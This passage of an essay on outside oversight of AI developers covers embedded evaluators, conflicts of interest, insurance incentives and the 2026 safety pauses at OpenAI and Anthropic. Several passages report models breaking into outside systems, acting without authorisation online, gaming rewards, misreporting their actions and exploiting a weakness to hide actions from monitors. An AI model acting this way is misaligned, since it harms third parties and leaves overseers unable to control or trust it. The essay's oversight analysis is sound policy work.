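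Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason not to publish them, but a government agency or a second evaluator could still read the full version in private and say whether it supported METR's conclusions. McCandlish also said that this project began before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them, so the new terms may lead to fewer redactions.

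Nobody has measured whether METR's presence makes Anthropic's managers put more effort into safety. On the day METR published, McCandlish promised a company report on its speed of progress and on new safety measures, but Anthropic may have planned these anyway. Publication could affect the managers through Anthropic's directors, investors and regulators, who all had a second opinion by the time its shares began trading two weeks later. In the release example, this would raise *p* if any of them was willing to block a hazardous model. If none was, it could still raise *L* by making an accident more damaging to the manager's reputation, since he could no longer claim that nobody had warned him.

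An evaluator inside the company can also ask about work that no test covers. A developer may neglect that work if it expects outsiders to look only at test scores. METR's approach to investigating incidents includes interviewing staff and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Those interviews are useful only if staff feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI disputed this and said it still planned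 to embed outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees who even suspect that Balesni is will probably say less to evaluators. An agreement that protects evaluators' right to publish should therefore also specify what employees may tell them.

### Money and other ties

The evaluators' sources of income differ a lot. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

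Accenture also has much more than a single evaluation contract at stake. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluation earns Accenture $10 million a year and the rest of the partnership earns it $500 million. If a harsh report had even a 3% chance of ending the partnership, it would cost Accenture an expected $15 million a year, more than the evaluation earns. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would clearly fail that test. Concern for its reputation may keep its reports honest, but Gujarat's auditors risked losing their certificates and most of them still skewed their readings.

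A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee still has a conflict of interest, though a weaker one. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an evaluator of frontier models cannot do its most important work without access to those models. If METR expected a harsh report to end its access, it might soften the report so that it could do more good later, even if its staff cared only about safety. Long agreements that a developer could not cancel because of an unwelcome finding would reduce this temptation.

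Developers also want protection from their evaluators, who could carry one company's secrets to another. One idea in the October talks was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, each developer could end up with its own small group of evaluators, and nobody could compare developers. METR signed an agreement with OpenAI in November as well, so the companies either dropped this idea or applied it only to individuals.

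An independent fund would remove more of the conflict. Like the central pool in Gujarat, it would collect money from all developers, for example in proportion to their spending on computing power, and choose the evaluators itself. The cost would be trivial for companies of this size, so they would probably object to losing control over who evaluates them.

### From promises to legal duties

Most of the American AI industry promised outside evaluation in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that it left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean a small team working inside the company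 or a consultant who reviews the safety policy once a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most since then, through Anthropic's arrangement with METR in October and OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. But both companies had already promised to expand outside evaluation when they signed the accord, so it probably explains little of what they did. The other four signatories had made no comparable promise, so their actions will be a better test of the accord's effect.

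Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that governments should set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. It also argued that governments should have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. These measures would give evaluators' findings the same kind of backing as the pollution readings in Gujarat.

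The states have moved in this direction with rules on audits. Anthropic backed SB 315, an Illinois transparency bill that provides for outside audits. The value of these audits depends heavily on who picks the auditor. If developers do, Gujarat's old system shows what can go wrong, even with certificates and penalties for false reports.

In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, much like the regulatory market that Bova and colleagues model. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. This is risky because the threat of lawsuits is part of *L*, the manager's loss from a hazardous release. Suppose lawsuits account for 10 of the 20 he loses. A certificate that removed this threat would halve his effort to 0.1, unless the certifier checked his work well enough to make up for it. And if certifiers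 compete for customers, the easiest one to satisfy will attract the most business. The state would need to find failures that certifiers missed and revoke their licences, which would be a vigilant incentive.

AB 1405, as introduced in the same year, would have required people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state, and would have let others report them for misconduct. A register of this kind, which Gujarat also had, makes it easier to punish a dishonest auditor, but only after somebody has discovered the dishonesty.

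### Would insurers be better watchers?

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents risks its own money, so it has a reason to find problems that a paid auditor might ignore. It can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. If the law or large customers required insurance, a refusal could keep a model off the market, which would give the insurer something close to a veto.

The release example shows when this would work. Suppose the courts would hold the developer liable for the whole harm of 80, but it has only 20 to pay with. The manager then behaves as if *L* were 20 and chooses an effort of 0.2. Now suppose a law requires the developer to buy insurance for the full 80. If the insurer can observe the manager's effort and sets the premium equal to the claims it expects, the premium is 80 times the chance of a hazardous release. The manager then chooses an effort of 0.8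 and pays a premium of 16. That premium covers the whole expected harm in advance, including the part the developer would be unable to pay after a release.

An insurer that cannot judge safety has to charge the same price whatever the manager does, so he has no reason to take care once he has bought the policy. The insurer expects this and charges 80. The release is worth only 60 to the manager, so he cancels it. Partial insurance can make him careless instead. Suppose there is no such law, and he chooses to insure 15 of the 20 he could lose, at a fixed price. He then bears only 5 of the loss, and his effort falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers usually reduce it by making customers bear part of each loss and by inspecting them.

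To inspect an AI developer, an insurer would need the same scarce experts that governments and evaluators want. Insurers set prices using records of past claims, and there are few claims from frontier AI and none from an AI catastrophe. Insurers should therefore be better at pricing common failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice, than catastrophes. An insurer gains when claims are lower than it expected, but competition will push prices down if claims stay low. So it may profit more from judging risks well than from reducing them.

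Catastrophes are the hardest case because no insurer could pay for one. Suppose a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. An annual premium of $5 billion would cover the average cost, and a large developer could perhaps afford it. But the insurer would need to have $500 billion on hand from the first day. A private insurer would be much more likely to cap its payments or exclude catastrophes from the policy. In the example with the compulsory policy, excluding the harm would return *L* to 20 and the manager's effort to 0.2. The insurer would also stop sending inspectors to look for that danger, since it would no longer have to pay for the damage.

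## Did outside power cause the safety pauses of 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their most advanced work for safety reasons. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether outside power makes AI developers more careful. No public account names a board, investor or government that demanded a pause. In most cases, managers seem to have reacted to accidents they could see, although fear of outsiders may have made them react more strongly.

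### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's first pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

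Anthropic also had accidents. Its Claude models got into the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests run by outside partners, and one model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused only the riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Nolan (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models.

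| Date | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Who decided, and any known outside demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Parts of the development of OpenAI's Astra model, and its release | Several weeks | It might have critical hacking abilities | OpenAI, which told the White House; no known demand |
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Time to secure its research systems | OpenAI; no known demand |
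| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | It wanted more evidence of safe behaviour first | OpenAI; no known demand |
| 31 August | Anthropic's outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments, some of which stayed paused | Accidents during outside tests | Anthropic; no known demand |
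| Late September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model got limited internet access | OpenAI; no known demand |
| 28 September | Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, for this version | It fell short of the company's safety standard | OpenAI; its safety committee's role is unknown |
| 30 November | The start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for Anthropic's next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Time to improve security and alignment | Anthropic; no known demand |

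The dates in August and November are those of the announcements, and some of the pauses had begun earlier.

### Did OpenAI's committee stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a natural case for using that power. The company had planned to release the model in October but held off. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor, and it sometimes tried to use outside services when this might be unsafe.

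It is not publicly known whether the committee ordered this decision, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company's safety decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording doesn't show what role the committee played in September.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The word "seemingly" is warranted, because managers might have withdrawn the model and made the same announcement if the committee had privately warned them that it would refuse the release.

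### Managers reacted to accidents

The simplest explanation for the pauses is that managers saw something go wrong and stopped to fix it. The repairs support this because they match the accidents. After the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored more of its training. After a model got through a network setting in September, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and had teams of AI agents attack the new defences before it resumed. A company that only wanted to impress a regulator could have made easier changes.

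One company's disclosure also led to safety work at a rival, without anyone having power over either company. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems, and that search led to Anthropic's own disclosures in July.

Anthropic also delayed some of its other work for safety before any of these accidents became public. In February it threw away three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. This suggests that managers sometimes take precautions without a public scandal or a visible threat. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic's own post, published after the accidents, when it had an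 obvious reason to mention earlier precautions.

But an accident both reveals a danger and makes outside action more likely, so managers could have paused in response to either. OpenAI did not pause in May, when its engineers saw unauthorised traffic without grasping its significance. By the time it paused, its agents had broken into another company, which could complain, sue or call in the authorities.

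The November delay fits this explanation least well. Amodei said it was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes him as wanting a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, including people from the teams that build its most advanced models.

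The delay is also more than Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy seems to require, since the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. It may have felt able to wait because by October it again had the best model. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

### Did they fear the government?

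In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, and the Senate both opened inquiries involving AI developers. Neither body publicly ordered any of these pauses, and neither company gave the inquiries as a reason. The inquiries could still have encouraged the pauses. An inquiry can hurt a company long before any penalty, because it takes up managers' time and may expose embarrassing documents, and a developer that had already paused could use the pause as evidence of good faith.

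OpenAI may also have worried about lawsuits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations could have grounds to sue. A second break-in would be harder to defend in court than the first, because the company could no longer claim it was unaware of the danger. This gave managers a good reason to stop quickly even if they thought regulators were weak.

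Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration about delaying Astra. By late September President Trump was dismissing calls for stronger guardrails and calling fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". He was due to meet executives from several AI companies the day after OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision hardly looks like an attempt to please him.

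However, The Next Web reports that the White House shut down a powerful new Anthropic model earlier in the year, soon after its release. This was government intervention, unlike the later pauses. It would have shown every developer that an administration hostile to safety rules might still step in.

State governments may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that when OpenAI shelved the model, a spokesperson said the company would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry and not just one company. The remark suggests that OpenAI had state regulation in mind when it announced the decision, but not that a state had asked it to shelve the model.

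Both companies were also asking for more regulation. OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Amodei's November proposals went further and would let regulators block commercial releases, internal use and training.

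Amodei's proposal makes more sense as an attempt to bind rivals than as an attempt to head off harsh regulation. A company that feared a harsh rule might ask for a mild one, but his proposal is not mild. OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). A developer that has already taken a precaution gains if the law requires its competitors to take it too.

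### Customers, staff and the share sale

The risk of losing customers can explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, even without pressure from regulators. Customers would soon notice a model that acted without permission and misreported what it had done, and a business that had given the model access to its files might never come back. Profit-seeking owners have good reason to prevent everyday failures like these.

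OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than the headlines suggested. It gave up an early release and some attention at its developer conference the next day. But it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it planned to use the shelved model's base for further training and later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

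Pressure from customers explains the August pauses less easily, because most victims of the break-ins were not customers. But a business considering giving an AI agent access to its systems would worry if it heard that similar agents had attacked someone else's. If caution helps to win business, a pause by one company puts pressure on the other to be cautious too.

Staff were pushing in the same direction. More than 1,100 people signed a staff letter about the pace of AI development, and Anthropic says some of its senior leaders were among them. Staff have no formal right to stop a training run, but OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how much power staff have when they act together. In 2026, the company's managers had reason to worry that staff would leave if it was not cautious enough.

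The coming share sales could have pushed managers toward pausing or away from it. A disaster just before a sale would scare investors off, but a long delay might too. Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June, the week after it confidentially filed for its listing, and Fortune (2026) noted that the timing was "raising some eyebrows". The call committed Anthropic to very little, because it applied only if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

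Anthropic announced its real delay on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. It might have kept quiet until then to protect the share price. Or the listing might have made the delay easier, because the company had raised its money and the founders had secured their majority of the votes. The published accounts do not say when Anthropic made the decision, so the dates fit either explanation.

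### What the timing can show

Timing can rule out some causes and make others more likely. Public shareholders who first bought Anthropic's shares in November could not have voted for its pauses in August. OpenAI stopped training straight after an accident and then fixed the fault behind it, which suggests that the accident prompted the pause.

The European Commission gained its power to withdraw models on 2 August, in the middle of the first pauses, so timing alone cannot show whether that power caused them. The companies' August posts do not mention the EU, which makes this unlikely, but managers rarely say publicly that they are acting out of fear.

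The lack of any order to pause is weak evidence too, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. In the release example, a committee that catches half of all hazardous models and imposes no penalty blocks 30% of all models. If it caught every hazardous model and imposed a penalty of 40, the manager would choose an effort of 1 and the committee would never block anything. There would also be no blocks if there were no committee, so the number of blocks cannot show whether a committee is very powerful or doesn't exist.

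Better evidence would come from comparing accidents known to outsiders with similar ones known only to the company. If managers paused just as readily after the secret ones, fear of outsiders was probably not the main reason. This comparison would require the companies' internal records. Lawsuits sometimes reveal such records, as the Musk case did with testimony about Altman's dismissal, but usually years later.

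### Why pauses are a poor measure of safety effort

Pauses are easy to count, but they mostly show how developers react to problems, not how much they do to prevent them. Suppose one developer uses 5% of its computing power to prevent accidents all year and never needs to stop. Another uses 1%, has an accident and halts all its training for two weeks, which is about 4% of the year. Both have given up roughly the same amount of training, but only the second appears in a table of pauses, even though the first is probably safer.

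Budgets and staff numbers would be better measures if developers published them regularly, but the published information is patchy. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though developers rarely publish such figures for safeguards. OpenAI has also said that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays", without giving an amount. Anthropic's figures of 150 engineers and 100 additional staff are hard to interpret without knowing how many people already worked on safety or how many later returned to their old jobs.

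Counts of problems are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That could mean it searched very thoroughly or that its systems were in poor shape, and both are probably true. Similarly, when an inspection improves a factory's record-keeping, its log may show more injuries even if no more occurred.

Test results measure how models behave, not how hard the company worked on safety. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face break-in in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and published the result shortly before it began selling Astra.

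Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" about misalignment as severe as its models showed in the July accidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

Outsiders often cannot discover what a company does not disclose. When Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July, neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything. If the company had kept quiet, these accidents might never have become public, and nobody would have wondered why it had not paused.

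Independent evaluators help to a limited extent. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published in October. The assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November have no access to its internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They may therefore see little of what staff tell one another about safety.

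### The 20% that OpenAI promised

An earlier promise by OpenAI shows how hard it is to check even a simple number. In July 2023 the company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research, over four years, on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI had broken up the team earlier that month, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

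The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the later total. The wording was unclear about whether the team would get 20 units every year or 5 units a year for four years.

The 20% that OpenAI reported for monitoring in 2026 is a share of the computing power used by the monitored activity, not of the company's total. If that activity took up a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add only about 5% to the total. Such percentages are weak evidence of safety effort unless the company also publishes the total and lets somebody check it. With the 2023 pledge, the researchers knew that the promised computing power had not arrived, but the public found out only when some of them talked to a reporter ten months later.
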